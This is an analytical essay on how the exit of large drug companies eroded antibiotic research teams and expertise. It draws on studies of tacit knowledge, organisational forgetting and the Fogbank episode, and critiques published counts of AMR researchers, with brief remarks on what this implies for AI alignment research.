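# The loss of antibiotic research expertise after large drug companies left, and what it implies for AI alignment research

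## How large companies built antibiotic research and why most of them left

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. Scientists discovered more than 20 classes of them between the 1940s and the 1960s, and by the early 1980s nearly every drug company had a department to discover and develop them. Most of the large companies have since closed theirs. New drugs are still needed because microbes evolve the ability to survive drugs that used to kill them, which is called antimicrobial resistance (AMR). *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* (Gargate, Laws and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that links AMR to 4.71 million deaths in 2021.

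The closures raise the question of whether the ability to do research that society still needs disappears when companies stop paying for it. Once teams break up, a later employer may find that nobody can still do what they did, even though their papers survive and scientists who change jobs do not quickly forget their chemistry. The same question applies to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not.

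### From a soil microbe to a drug

Most classes of antibiotic come from natural products, the chemicals that living organisms make. Soil bacteria produce some of these to compete with their neighbours. The microbiologist Selman Waksman used this fact to search for drugs systematically, isolating actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, and testing whether they stopped other bacteria growing. This method led to streptomycin and, through the 1970s, to many other drugs. It requires microbiologists who can grow unfamiliar organisms, and it produces a strain collection, a store of living or freeze-dried microbes that a later team can regrow and test again. The other common starting point is a compound library, a store of purified chemicals or extracts. Biochemists and screening specialists test these against whole bacteria or against a target, a single bacterial protein that they hope to block.

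A sample that shows the wanted activity is called a hit, and most hits fail. Some also poison human cells, and others are antibiotics discovered decades ago. Natural-product chemists separate the active chemical from the rest of the broth and work out its structure. Medicinal chemists then make variants of it, while microbiologists measure the lowest concentration that stops bacterial growth and track how quickly resistance appears. They are looking for a lead, a compound good enough to justify a full programme of animal tests.

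This step is especially hard for Gram-negative bacteria, which cause many dangerous hospital infections. Gargate and colleagues explain that these bacteria have an additional outer membrane that keeps many chemicals out, and pumps that expel much of what gets in. A compound can therefore block its target in a test tube but have no effect on the living cell. A chemist who has spent years on the problem may have an intuition for which molecules will get through. This intuition is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and never fully write down.

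Pharmacologists next treat infected animals to find a dose that works, toxicologists look for harmful effects, and process chemists or fermentation engineers learn to make the substance in quantity. Infectious-disease physicians, statisticians and specialists in drug regulation then run trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II gives the drug to a modest number of patients, and Phase III usually compares it with an existing treatment in many more. Gargate and colleagues estimate that the whole path takes about 13 years and costs about $1.2 billion, roughly $900 million of it before launch. They estimate that Phase III is the most expensive stage, at about $270 million. Roughly nine in ten potential drugs fail in human testing (Los Angeles Times, 2020), so a company needs several candidates to have a fair chance of one product.

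### The exits

At the start of the 1980s virtually all drug companies did antibiotic research, according to the review *Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*. The main dates after that are these:

- 1980: 25 large companies had antibacterial discovery programmes, by the count that Ciabuschi and Lindahl (2018), in *The Decline of Innovation in the Antibiotics Industry*, give.
- 2011: Pfizer closed its antibacterial unit at Groton, Connecticut.
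- 2014: four of the 25 remained, by the same count. Two more programmes, at AstraZeneca and Cubist, closed soon afterwards.
- 2018: Novartis ended its antimicrobial research, with the loss of 140 jobs. Chemistry World listed AstraZeneca, Sanofi, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Allergan among other recent departures.
- 2023: Johnson & Johnson stopped its research on infectious diseases and vaccines, as the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark* (2026) records. The foundation is a Dutch non-profit that scores drug companies on their conduct.

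The fall from 25 companies to four is the best-known figure in this history, but it is often misdated. *Assessing the Antibiotic Resistance in Food Lactic Acid Bacteria* (Refaat, Erdem and colleagues, 2025) gives the second number as "4 in 2018". That is the year Ciabuschi and Lindahl published the chapter the figure comes from, and the chapter counts four companies in 2014 and two further closures since. The chapter's 2014 figure is itself shaky, because the article it cites, by Boucher and colleagues, was published in 2009. The chapter adapts its chart of withdrawals from a 2014 article by Kinch and colleagues.

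Other counts differ because their compilers used different criteria. In 2012, *Ready for a world without antibiotics?* reported that five of 15 companies with earlier discovery programmes were still active. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark 2020* counts more than 20 large companies active in the 1980s and "only a handful" by 2020. Gargate and colleagues count 18 major companies that have left since the 1990s and say that GSK (formerly GlaxoSmithKline) also left between 2016 and 2019. The claim about GSK is wrong, since it had the largest antimicrobial pipeline of any large company in 2026.

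The number of companies doing antibiotic research has certainly fallen, though the exact figures are uncertain. A count of companies is also a crude guide to the amount of research, because a merger lowers the count by one even if every scientist stays. Still, *Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* says that mergers did speed up the closing of research departments. Spending is a better guide where it has been measured. At a group of 15 companies, it fell from $1.9 billion in 2016 to $1.2 billion in 2018, according to an industry alliance's figures in the Los Angeles Times.

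Poor sales explain much of why companies left. Patients take an antibiotic for a week or two, while they may take a diabetes drug for life, and doctors hold the best new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria have fewer chances to adapt. Only five of the 16 branded antimicrobials approved between 2000 and 2017 earned more than $100 million a year, according to a Duke University study cited by Chemistry World. Gargate and colleagues describe sales of that size as about ten times lower than the $1.2 billion development cost, but this compares one year's sales with the cost of the whole project. Ten years of such sales would nearly repay that cost, before subtracting the costs of making and selling the drug and without any return for the 13-year wait. Lifetime sales, which Ciabuschi and Lindahl provide, are a better measure. Antibiotics approved in the United States from 1990 to 1994 sold about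 $2.4 billion each over their commercial lives (in 2000 dollars), compared with $3.7 billion for heart drugs and $4.2 billion for drugs acting on the nervous system. Antibiotics brought in money, but a company could expect more from spending its research budget on other drugs.

Companies also had scientific reasons to leave. After decades of screening, soil actinomycetes no longer yielded new compounds, as *Antimicrobial agents* recounts. Companies had meanwhile moved from natural products towards synthetic chemistry, and once they could read whole bacterial genomes, in the mid-1990s, they searched those for new drug targets. *Antibiotic Resistance Crisis* says that these efforts produced few drug candidates for the time they took. Ciabuschi and Lindahl cite success rates of about 7% for antibiotic searches at GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, roughly a tenth of the rate in other fields of medicine.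 Reviewers disagree about how much each cause mattered. Gargate and colleagues think the economic barriers did most to drive companies out, while *Antimicrobial agents* names both the lack of scientific progress and the financial risk. A company that left because its searches kept failing may have lost less expertise than one that left only because of poor sales, which may have given up a skill that worked.

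### The position in 2026

The Access to Medicine Foundation assessed seven large research-based companies for its March 2026 edition. Their projects add up to 60.

| Company | Projects in 2026 | Change since 2021 | What the projects are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 30 | Still the largest | Vaccines and antibacterial drugs, three of them innovative |
| Shionogi | 8 | No figure given | The most innovative set of the seven |
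| Pfizer | 8 | Down from 13 | No medicine that meets a World Health Organization innovation criterion |
| Johnson & Johnson | 5 | Down 64% | Mostly adaptations of its tuberculosis drug bedaquiline |
| Otsuka | 4 | About the same | All on one new medicine, quabodepistat |
| Sanofi | 3 | Down 50% | Vaccines or adaptations of existing products |
| MSD (Merck & Co) | 2 | Down 85% | Both on one pneumococcal vaccine |

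The Access to Medicine Foundation reports 60 projects, a fall of 35% since its 2021 edition, which implies about 92 projects then. The two counts may not be fully comparable, because the foundation refined its measures between editions. It also added small firms, but it lists them separately and leaves their projects out of the 60. The reported percentages imply that Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi and MSD, which the foundation tracked in both editions, had about 46 projects between them in 2021. They have 18 now, so they account for about 28 of the 32 projects lost. A change in the list of companies is therefore very unlikely to explain the decline.

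The 60 projects on the foundation's list include vaccines and new versions of old drugs, so the total overstates how much companies are searching for new antibiotics. Only GSK, Otsuka and Shionogi are still developing innovative antimicrobial medicines. A company can have several projects on the list without employing anyone who could turn a new hit into a lead.

Small firms now do much of that work. The Access to Medicine Foundation assessed eight of them, and its *Tools to fight AMR exist, but industry-wide action is needed* (2026) reports that they have 18 projects, almost a quarter of all those it examined. Six of the eight have at least one innovative medicine. Large companies' share is much smaller when only antibiotics are counted. *Antibiotic development economic regulatory and societal challenges* (2021) reports that they accounted for only four of the 42 antibiotics then under development.

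These firms are fragile. The foundation had meant to assess a ninth, Pulmocide, until the company ended the mid-stage trial of its only relevant project in January 2026. Small firms can fail even after bringing a drug to market. Achaogen launched the antibiotic plazomicin in the United States in 2018, against a group of bacteria that the World Health Organization ranks among its most urgent targets, and went bankrupt in April 2019. Small developers have traditionally hoped to sell their candidates to a larger company with the money for late trials and a worldwide sales force. Each exit by a large company removes a possible buyer, which weakens research at other firms too.

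### People, materials and records

The research capacity a field needs to produce results has three parts: skilled people in working teams, materials such as strain collections and compound libraries, and records of what earlier teams tried and what happened. When a research unit closes, these parts can end up in different places. Novartis, for instance, planned to sell the licences to its projects, including a drug in Phase II trials, so a buyer could continue work on the compounds. Kevin Outterson, a professor of health law at Boston University, told Chemistry World at the time that most of the 140 people let go would find work outside antibiotics for good. His forecast, made without a count of where they went, shows why the number of drug candidates can hold steady while the researchers disperse.

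Experienced staff are the hardest part of a research programme to replace because much of what they know is tacit. When work stops or staff leave, an organisation can lose know-how even if it keeps its samples and reports, a decline called organisational forgetting. It may also lose absorptive capacity, the ability to judge and use outside research, which depends on having experts of its own. A large company that closed its antibacterial unit years ago might therefore struggle to tell a promising drug candidate from a poor one, even if a new subsidy made it want to buy one. The review *Antibiotic Discovery and Resistance* describes a shrinking pool of experts and says that the small firms and universities that took over the work already have too few people able to lead a research programme.

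A company can withdraw from a line of research by abandoning it or absorbing it, and both could happen to alignment research. It abandons the research when it closes the programme and the staff disperse, as at Novartis. It absorbs the research when it keeps the researchers but moves them to work that serves its products. Ciabuschi and Lindahl note that many drug companies moved scientific talent from antibiotics to more profitable fields. In an AI company, people who used to study whether a model deceives its users might instead spend their time making it more pleasant to talk to. Abandonment usually makes the news, but absorption is much harder to see from outside because the same people still work at the same company, perhaps under the same job titles.

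## How a research field loses know-how: theory and measurements from other fields

Sociologists have studied why reports and samples are often not enough for a later team to continue a closed unit's work. Economists and government auditors have measured parts of the loss of know-how at an aircraft plant, universities and a weapons factory.

### What written records leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, argued that all knowledge rests partly on rules that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. In algebra, one of his examples, a teacher can dictate the steps for solving an equation, such as changing a term's sign when it changes sides. But the pupil must already know that x means the same in chalk as in print, that it can stand for a different number in the next problem, and endlessly many other things. Collins compared learning such rules to picking up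 a language. The idea goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who said that people know more than they can tell.

Collins studied the effect by following physicists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The laser either worked or did not, so he could easily tell who had learned the technique. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins reported in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that no scientist had succeeded from written sources alone. Nor had anyone whose informant was a go-between who had never built the laser.

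Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the lead joining a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and copied it. Physicists who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

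That explanation takes a few sentences, so this knowledge could have been written down. It was missing from the articles, apparently because nobody realized that a reader would need it. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, describes how trying to repeat a study makes researchers think about the skill and experience it requires. A unit about to close could probably record more of its methods than most units do, but its staff might discover what they left out only by watching newcomers try to follow the instructions.

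Tacit knowledge can spread slowly even while the experts are still working. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. No one in the West repeated their results until 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

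In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked what happens when the experts stop working altogether. The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project at first expected the bomb to be the easy part, once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped, and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Later designers would have to reinvent much of the work, even if they had the old documents.

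The American weapons laboratories have so far avoided this loss of know-how. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began fieldwork at the Livermore laboratory in 1987, describes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It* how they recruited and trained a new generation without nuclear tests. The laboratories still had budgets and experienced designers to teach the recruits, while a closed drug unit has neither. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, alongside the loss of its materials and institutions.

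### How fast an organisation forgets

A simple equation describes organisational forgetting:

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + new learning

K(t) is the organisation's stock of usable know-how in year t. The rate of loss, d, is the share of that stock lost each year because people leave, skills fade or routines are no longer practised. If d is 10%, an organisation that starts the year with 100 units of know-how keeps 90 and must learn 10 more to get back to 100. If it learns nothing, it has (1 − d)ⁿ of its original stock after n years, so modest differences in d lead to large differences in how much know-how remains over the decades since drug companies began to leave antibiotics.

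| Yearly loss (d) | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 39% | 8% | Under 1% | Almost nothing |

The rates of 5% and 10% are illustrations. The 39% comes from *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), a study of how Lockheed built its L-1011 TriStar airliner between 1970 and 1984. Benkard analysed Lockheed's data on direct labour hours for 238 of the 250 planes. Engineers had long expected labour per plane to follow a learning curve, falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The first 112 planes fitted this rule well. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181 in March 1980, after Lockheed had spent ten years building the plane.

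Benkard attributes the rise to the airline slump of the 1970s. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and an aircraft company that lays off workers in a slump often cannot get the same people back when orders return. To test this, he replaced cumulative output in the learning curve with a stock of experience that shrinks every month and grows with each plane built, which is the stock equation above in monthly steps. His best estimate was that 96% of the stock survived each month, which compounds to a loss of 39% a year. The change removed roughly three-quarters of the variation that the original learning curve could not explain. Benkard also tested whether a 1977 strike, the cost of speeding up production, or the prices of labour and materials could account for the pattern, and none did.

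Research laboratories probably lose know-how more slowly than Lockheed did, since a chemist with a doctorate and 15 years' practice is unlikely to lose two-fifths of that expertise in a year. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers take junior workers' jobs during layoffs, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry. He noted that the three where economists had found it (aircraft, ships and service franchises) all depend heavily on labour and on what individual workers learn, and have relatively high staff turnover. He also inferred the loss from output and hours worked, without records of who left.

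His figure also applies to only one company. A scientist who moves to a competitor reduces the old employer's stock of know-how but not the field's, so d should be lower for a field than for the companies in it, provided some of them are still hiring.

Benkard's other result applies to companies that keep their researchers but move them to different work. Lockheed built a shorter version of the plane, the L-1011-500, in the same plants. Only about 70% of the experience from the earlier versions carried over, and the first plane of the new type needed about 25% more labour than one of the old type would have. He takes 70% as an upper limit for what would carry over between two different aircraft. If research skills are anywhere near as specific, antibacterial chemists who spend a decade on cancer drugs will remain good chemists but lose some of their skill at developing antibacterial drugs.

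### The expertise needed to use outside research

A company that has stopped its own research often can't make up for it by buying or reading about other people's. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) explained why in *Absorptive Capacity*. In their account, absorptive capacity involves recognising the value of outside information, taking it in and applying it commercially. When a university group publishes a promising compound, someone at the firm has to know enough about earlier compounds that looked equally promising to see that the result matters. That person needs colleagues who know enough to follow the explanation, and the firm needs people who can develop the compound. Firms acquire most of this knowledge as a by-product of doing research themselves.

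In the stock equation, new learning therefore depends on K. Suppose a firm takes in outside knowledge each year equal to a fraction a of what it already knows. Then K(t+1) = (1 − d + a)K(t), so the stock grows if a is larger than d and shrinks if it is smaller. A firm with no stock learns nothing, even if it has access to outside research. It can still hire an expert to start again, but nobody on its staff can assess the candidates. Cohen and Levinthal warned that in fast-moving fields, a firm that stops investing may not notice when the field becomes worth re-entering, and each year away makes returning harder.

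The evidence for this theory is less direct than Benkard's. Cohen and Levinthal compared research spending across American manufacturing industries, using survey answers from research managers about where useful outside knowledge came from and how relevant it was. The patterns they found are consistent with firms investing in research partly to learn from others. They did not follow firms that had closed a laboratory to measure how much worse those firms became at judging outside work, so the size of that effect is unknown.

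### Losing people compared with losing buildings

Closing a unit usually removes people and equipment together, which makes it hard to tell which loss does the damage. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) separates the two by studying German universities, where the Nazi government dismissed scientists and Allied bombing later destroyed facilities. The dismissals fell mostly on Jewish scientists, as Waldinger explains in a 2012 draft, so a department's losses did not depend on whether its research was going well. He could therefore compare departments by how many scientists they lost and, separately, by how badly their buildings were bombed.

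When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary). Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. The effect of losing facilities faded, but the effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run. Departments that lost star scientists did much worse, which Waldinger attributes to stars helping to attract other good scientists.

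Waldinger's study is the best evidence that people matter more than materials, but it applies only partly to antibiotics. A university with money can rebuild a laboratory to the old plan, but it cannot replace a collection of microbes if nobody knows where the originals came from. The small effect Waldinger found from losing buildings therefore does not show that companies could safely discard their samples. Much modern research also depends on equipment that physicists in the 1930s worked without.

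Waldinger expected the colleagues of dismissed scientists to publish less afterwards, but found no discernible effect on established scholars, according to Clarivate, a company that analyses research publications. Younger scientists did suffer. The result for established scholars fits poorly with the idea that know-how resides in teams, since losing teammates should then have reduced their output. One reading is that scientists of the time could often work alone, so the damage came through training and recruitment. An antibiotic programme depends more on cooperation, because a medicinal chemist cannot decide which variant to make next until a microbiologist has tested the last one. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution in assuming that skilled people lose much when their team breaks up.

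Losing a leading scientist can even help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compared areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher had died while still active with similar areas whose leaders had lived. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, but scientists who had never worked with the researcher published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the researcher during his or her lifetime.

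This result about fields is compatible with Waldinger's, which was about departments. A department can decline for decades while its subject flourishes elsewhere, and many of the scientists who lost their posts in Germany went on working abroad. The comparison with antibiotics is limited because a scientist's death leaves the area's grants and jobs open to newcomers, whereas a company that closes its antibacterial unit removes the jobs along with the experts. Where funding continues, the departure of the old experts may do less harm than it seems to, and may do some good if they were attached to a method that had stopped working.

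### Remaking Fogbank

The United States has tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads, after losing most of its knowledge of the process. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, needed Fogbank again in 2000 to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

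NNSA knew that this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, spend two years on trial runs, and practise in the pilot plant in the meantime. The new plant opened about a year late. The pilot work stopped in 2003 when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, then resumed on a smaller scale than planned. NNSA had also considered an easier substitute material in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had noted that such confidence is often misplaced. In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank turned out to have problems, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

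GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept the factory that assembles the warheads on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice, so NNSA spent more on preventing the loss of know-how there than on repairing the process it had forgotten.

NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank but conceded that retirements had complicated the work, according to answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The Center, which campaigns for arms reduction, reads the GAO report as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. The dates partly support this reading. The new plant started in about spring 2006, and NNSA says it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. That is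 about the two years NNSA had originally allowed, and GAO notes that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the programme was delayed. Better management might have prevented the delay to the warhead, but NNSA had set aside those two years to relearn the process and would still have needed to do so.

Engineers at the Oak Ridge plant repeatedly failed to duplicate Fogbank over several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. NNSA reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original staff were no longer available, according to a Los Alamos laboratory journal article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* identifies an impurity as the main point of that article. Historic Mysteries, a popular website and so a weak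 source, gives the fullest explanation. It says the original material contained an important impurity that the new batches lacked because the engineers were cleaning their ingredients too carefully. If this is right, the original staff may never have known that the impurity mattered, and interviewing them before they retired might not have helped.

NNSA knew that its predecessors had made the material, and existing warheads still contained some of it for comparison. A drug company returning to antibiotics would lack this advantage, because it would not know in advance that the new molecule it was looking for existed.

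### Why teams disappear before skills

The stock equation represents know-how as a single quantity, which implies that a surplus of one skill can make up for a shortage of another. In drug discovery it often can't, since three toxicologists can't do the work of a missing medicinal chemist. If a project needs five specialisms and has one expert in each, and each expert independently has a 25% chance of staying in the field, the chance that all five stay is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The 25% is an assumption that would have to be replaced with career data on antibiotic researchers.

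The skills themselves last longer, because other people in the field have them too. With n experts in a specialism, the chance that they all leave is 0.75ⁿ, so the chance that each of the five specialisms keeps at least one expert is (1 − 0.75ⁿ)⁵. This is about 15% with four experts per specialism and about 98% with twenty.

A field with twenty experts in each of five specialisms might consist of twenty teams of five. If about 25 of the 100 experts remain, the field has a 98% chance of keeping at least one expert in every specialism, but only about a 2% chance of keeping even one complete team. The remaining experts are mostly in different places, with few of their old colleagues, so anyone who wants a working team has to find them, hire them and give them time to learn to work together. In a field of four teams, about five of the twenty experts remain, and the chance that they cover all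 five specialisms is only 15%. Fields therefore lose their teams long before their skills, and small fields are the ones that risk losing the skills as well. If reviving a specialism takes two remaining experts rather than one, the chance of having enough in every specialism falls from 15% to about 0.1% in the small field, but only from 98% to 88% in the large one.

However, experts do not leave independently. A closure puts a whole department out of work on the same day, and a fall in investment affects every employer at once. The table below compares the original assumption with two alternatives that keep the average chance of staying at 25%. Under "shared fortunes", the field is equally likely to do well or badly, and each expert has a 45% chance of staying if it does well and a 5% chance if it does badly. Under "one weak specialism", experts in four specialisms have a 30% chance of staying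 and those in the fifth have a 5% chance, perhaps because other industries pay them much more.

| Experts per specialism | Independent | Shared fortunes | One weak specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 15% | 31% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% | 64% |

*Chance that every specialism keeps at least one expert.*

Size protects a field much less under either alternative. With shared fortunes, a small field does better than before, because in good times most of its skills survive together. The large field's chance of keeping all five skills drops from 98% to 55%, because in bad times that chance is only 11% even with twenty experts per specialism. With one weak specialism, the outcome depends almost entirely on the skill that is hardest to retain, so the headcount for the whole field could look healthy while that skill was disappearing.

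Colleagues may also move together, which makes a team more likely to survive. If each team either stayed whole or left whole, an original team would have a 25% chance of surviving intact instead of 0.1%, and a field of four teams would keep at least one complete team 68% of the time. Real closures fall between these extremes. The chance is closer to 25% for scientists who found a small company together or whose unit finds a buyer, and closer to 0.1% for those who each look for a job alone. A funder who wants to save a working team therefore has to act before its members accept separate offers.

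## Counts of antibiotic researchers, papers and careers

Most of the published figures on the loss of antibiotic researchers come from one report, *Leaving the Lab* (2024), by the AMR Industry Alliance, a coalition of 77 drug and diagnostics companies and 10 trade associations. The Alliance estimated that about 3,000 people worldwide were researching antimicrobial resistance (AMR), with a range of 1,218 to 4,726. By its count, the number of people writing papers on antibiotics and antifungal drugs fell from 3,599 in 1995 to 1,827 in 2020, and the number of papers fell from 586 in 1995 to 187 in 2022. It also followed about 150 people who had worked at companies that gave up AMR research, and reported that only 10% were still in the field by their second job change.

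The Alliance printed its methods in an appendix, so readers can check these figures. Most of them measure something narrower than the headlines suggest.

### How the Alliance arrived at 3,000

Nobody keeps a register of antibiotic researchers. In the AMR Industry Alliance's *What Happens When the Last AMR Researcher Turns Off the Lights* (2024), Alliance spokesman Daniel O'Keefe conceded that counting them all directly is impossible. The report instead averages three indirect estimates, each with a low and a high end.

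One estimate starts from the 818 treatment projects that were running in 2020, according to the Global AMR R&D Hub, which tracks investment in the field. The low end uses one researcher per project, and the high end uses 10.12, the average number of authors on antimicrobial trial papers that year. Another estimate takes the highest yearly number of authors between 2018 and 2020 and adds the people behind patents, with the same range of 1 to 10.12 people per patent. (The published range implies about 1,846 authors and 168 patents.) The remaining estimate repeats that sum using only authors with at least three such papers in their career.

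| Basis of the estimate | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the Hub's database | 818 | 8,278 |
| All authors, plus patents | 2,014 | 3,546 |
| Authors with three or more papers, plus patents | 821 | 2,353 |
| Average | 1,218 | 4,726 |

The midpoint of the two averages is 2,972, which the Alliance rounds to 3,000.

The estimates behind the range of 1,218 to 4,726 run from 818 to 8,278, so the range is not a margin of error. Most of that spread comes from a guess about how many people work on each project or patent. Trial papers have long author lists because doctors at many hospitals recruit the patients, so ten people is probably too many for a typical patent. One person can also be an author, an inventor and a member of several projects, and the appendix describes no step for removing duplicates. Counting authors by year lowers the estimate, because it misses everyone who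 published no trial that year, and a company chemist may never publish one.

Company spending offers a rough check on the figure of 3,000 researchers. The Alliance's chair wrote in Think Global Health that 34 of its members spend about $2 billion a year on AMR-related research. Even if those companies employed all 3,000 researchers, that would be roughly $670,000 each, and the 3,000 also include people at universities and hospitals. Clinical trials, vaccines and outside contractors may account for much of the spending, but the high amount per researcher gives some reason to suspect that 3,000 is too low. The figure could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

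### The comparison with cancer and HIV

The AMR Industry Alliance compared its figure of 3,000 AMR researchers with "as many as 46,000" for cancer and 5,000 for HIV/AIDS. The AMR figure is the midpoint of its range, but the other two are the high ends of theirs. The body of the same report gives midpoints of 29,500 for cancer and 3,900 for HIV/AIDS.

The estimates also draw on different sources. Those for cancer and HIV rest only on papers and patents, for lack of a project database, while the AMR estimate includes the Hub's projects. Leaving those projects out lowers the midpoint of the AMR estimate to about 2,200.

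| Comparison | AMR | Cancer | HIV/AIDS | Cancer researchers per AMR researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the headline | 3,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 | 15 |
| Midpoints | 3,000 | 29,500 | 3,900 | 10 |
| Midpoints, papers and patents only | 2,200 | 29,500 | 3,900 | 13 |

The two mistakes largely cancel, so the headline ratio is close to what a consistent method would have given. Cancer research is clearly many times larger than AMR research on any of these measures. HIV research is less than twice the size of AMR research, a difference well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

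Some later sources repeated the numbers without their qualifications. Think Global Health dropped the words "as many as". So did Henry Skinner, head of the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotic firms, in *Antibiotic innovation is ailing. ‘Brain drain’ may kill it* (2024), an article that ran in STAT before the AMR Industry Alliance republished it. CIDRAP's *Report warns of 'brain drain' from antibiotic research and development* (2024) kept the phrase but did not explain how the Alliance made its estimates. *Multi-year analysis of the global preclinical antibacterial pipeline*, a scientific review, cites the 3,000 figure and puts oncology at about ten times as many, which matches the midpoints.

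The AMR Industry Alliance's members would gain from the subsidies it recommends. Its press release mentions the PASTEUR Act, an American bill under which the government would pay for new antibiotics by subscription. Comparing a midpoint with upper bounds helps the case for subsidies, but including the Hub's projects weakens it by making the AMR workforce look larger, so the Alliance does not seem to have chosen every method to suit its argument.

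Some of the experts who endorsed the findings had also contributed to them. John Rex, a physician and antibiotic developer, wrote in AMR.Solutions' *Leaving the lab* (2024) that "multiple approaches" had validated his long-held impression of decline. Jennifer Leeds, who led antibacterial discovery at Novartis, later wrote that the data "clearly demonstrate" a fall in researchers. The Alliance thanks both for their contributions. The approaches are also not independent of each other, since all three estimates use the same figure of 10.12 people and two use the same papers and patents.

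### What the paper and patent counts measure

The count comes from a search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, for clinical trials with the name of a listed drug in the title. The list contains established drugs, from amikacin to vancomycin. The count therefore includes a doctor who compares two doses of amoxicillin for ear infections, but not a chemist who publishes a new way to get molecules through the Gram-negative outer membrane, because the chemist's paper is not a trial and the molecule is not on the list. The number of authors halved between 1995 and 2020, which means that fewer people were testing antibiotics on patients. This decline could have happened without the loss of any discovery chemists, though the company closures make that unlikely.

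Trials are a small part of the literature on antibiotic resistance. For *Bibliometric Insights Into the Evolving Landscape of Antibiotic Resistance Research* (2024), Dagli, Haque and Kumar searched PubMed for "antibiotic resistance" and got 252,657 results. They analysed 2,962 randomised trials from these, or about 1.2%.

The counts have problems even as a measure of trials. The AMR Industry Alliance describes the 586 papers from 1995 as being on antimicrobials, so they may include papers on antifungal drugs. Adding the 29 antifungal papers from 2022 to that year's 187 on antibiotics would make the fall 63% instead of 68%. The number of authors fell less than the number of papers because author lists grew, from about six people per paper in 1995 to about ten in 2020. The number of people with at least three papers reportedly fell from about 1,300 to under 700. The true fall is probably smaller,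 because the data stop in 2022 and someone who started publishing in 2019 had little time to reach three.

The comparisons with other diseases depend heavily on search terms. The Alliance found 35 times as many trial papers on cancer as on priority bacteria in 2022. It searched titles for general words such as "cancer" and "malignancy" to find the cancer papers. For bacteria, it searched for 12 scientific names, which did not include *Escherichia coli*, one of the most common causes of resistant infection. A trial with "urinary tract infection" or "pneumonia" in its title would count only if it also named one of the 12.

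The patent search has a similar fault. To remove cleaning products and medical devices, the authors excluded antibiotic patents that mentioned words such as "test", "surface" or "tissue", but those words also appear in descriptions of drugs. The authors describe no such exclusions for cancer, where the search found 2,388 patents, compared with 115 for antibiotics.

Fewer trials would still matter for research capacity, because trials need doctors who know infectious disease. In the United States, 44% of training posts in that specialty went unfilled in 2022, about twice the rate across all specialties.

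### Other counts of the field

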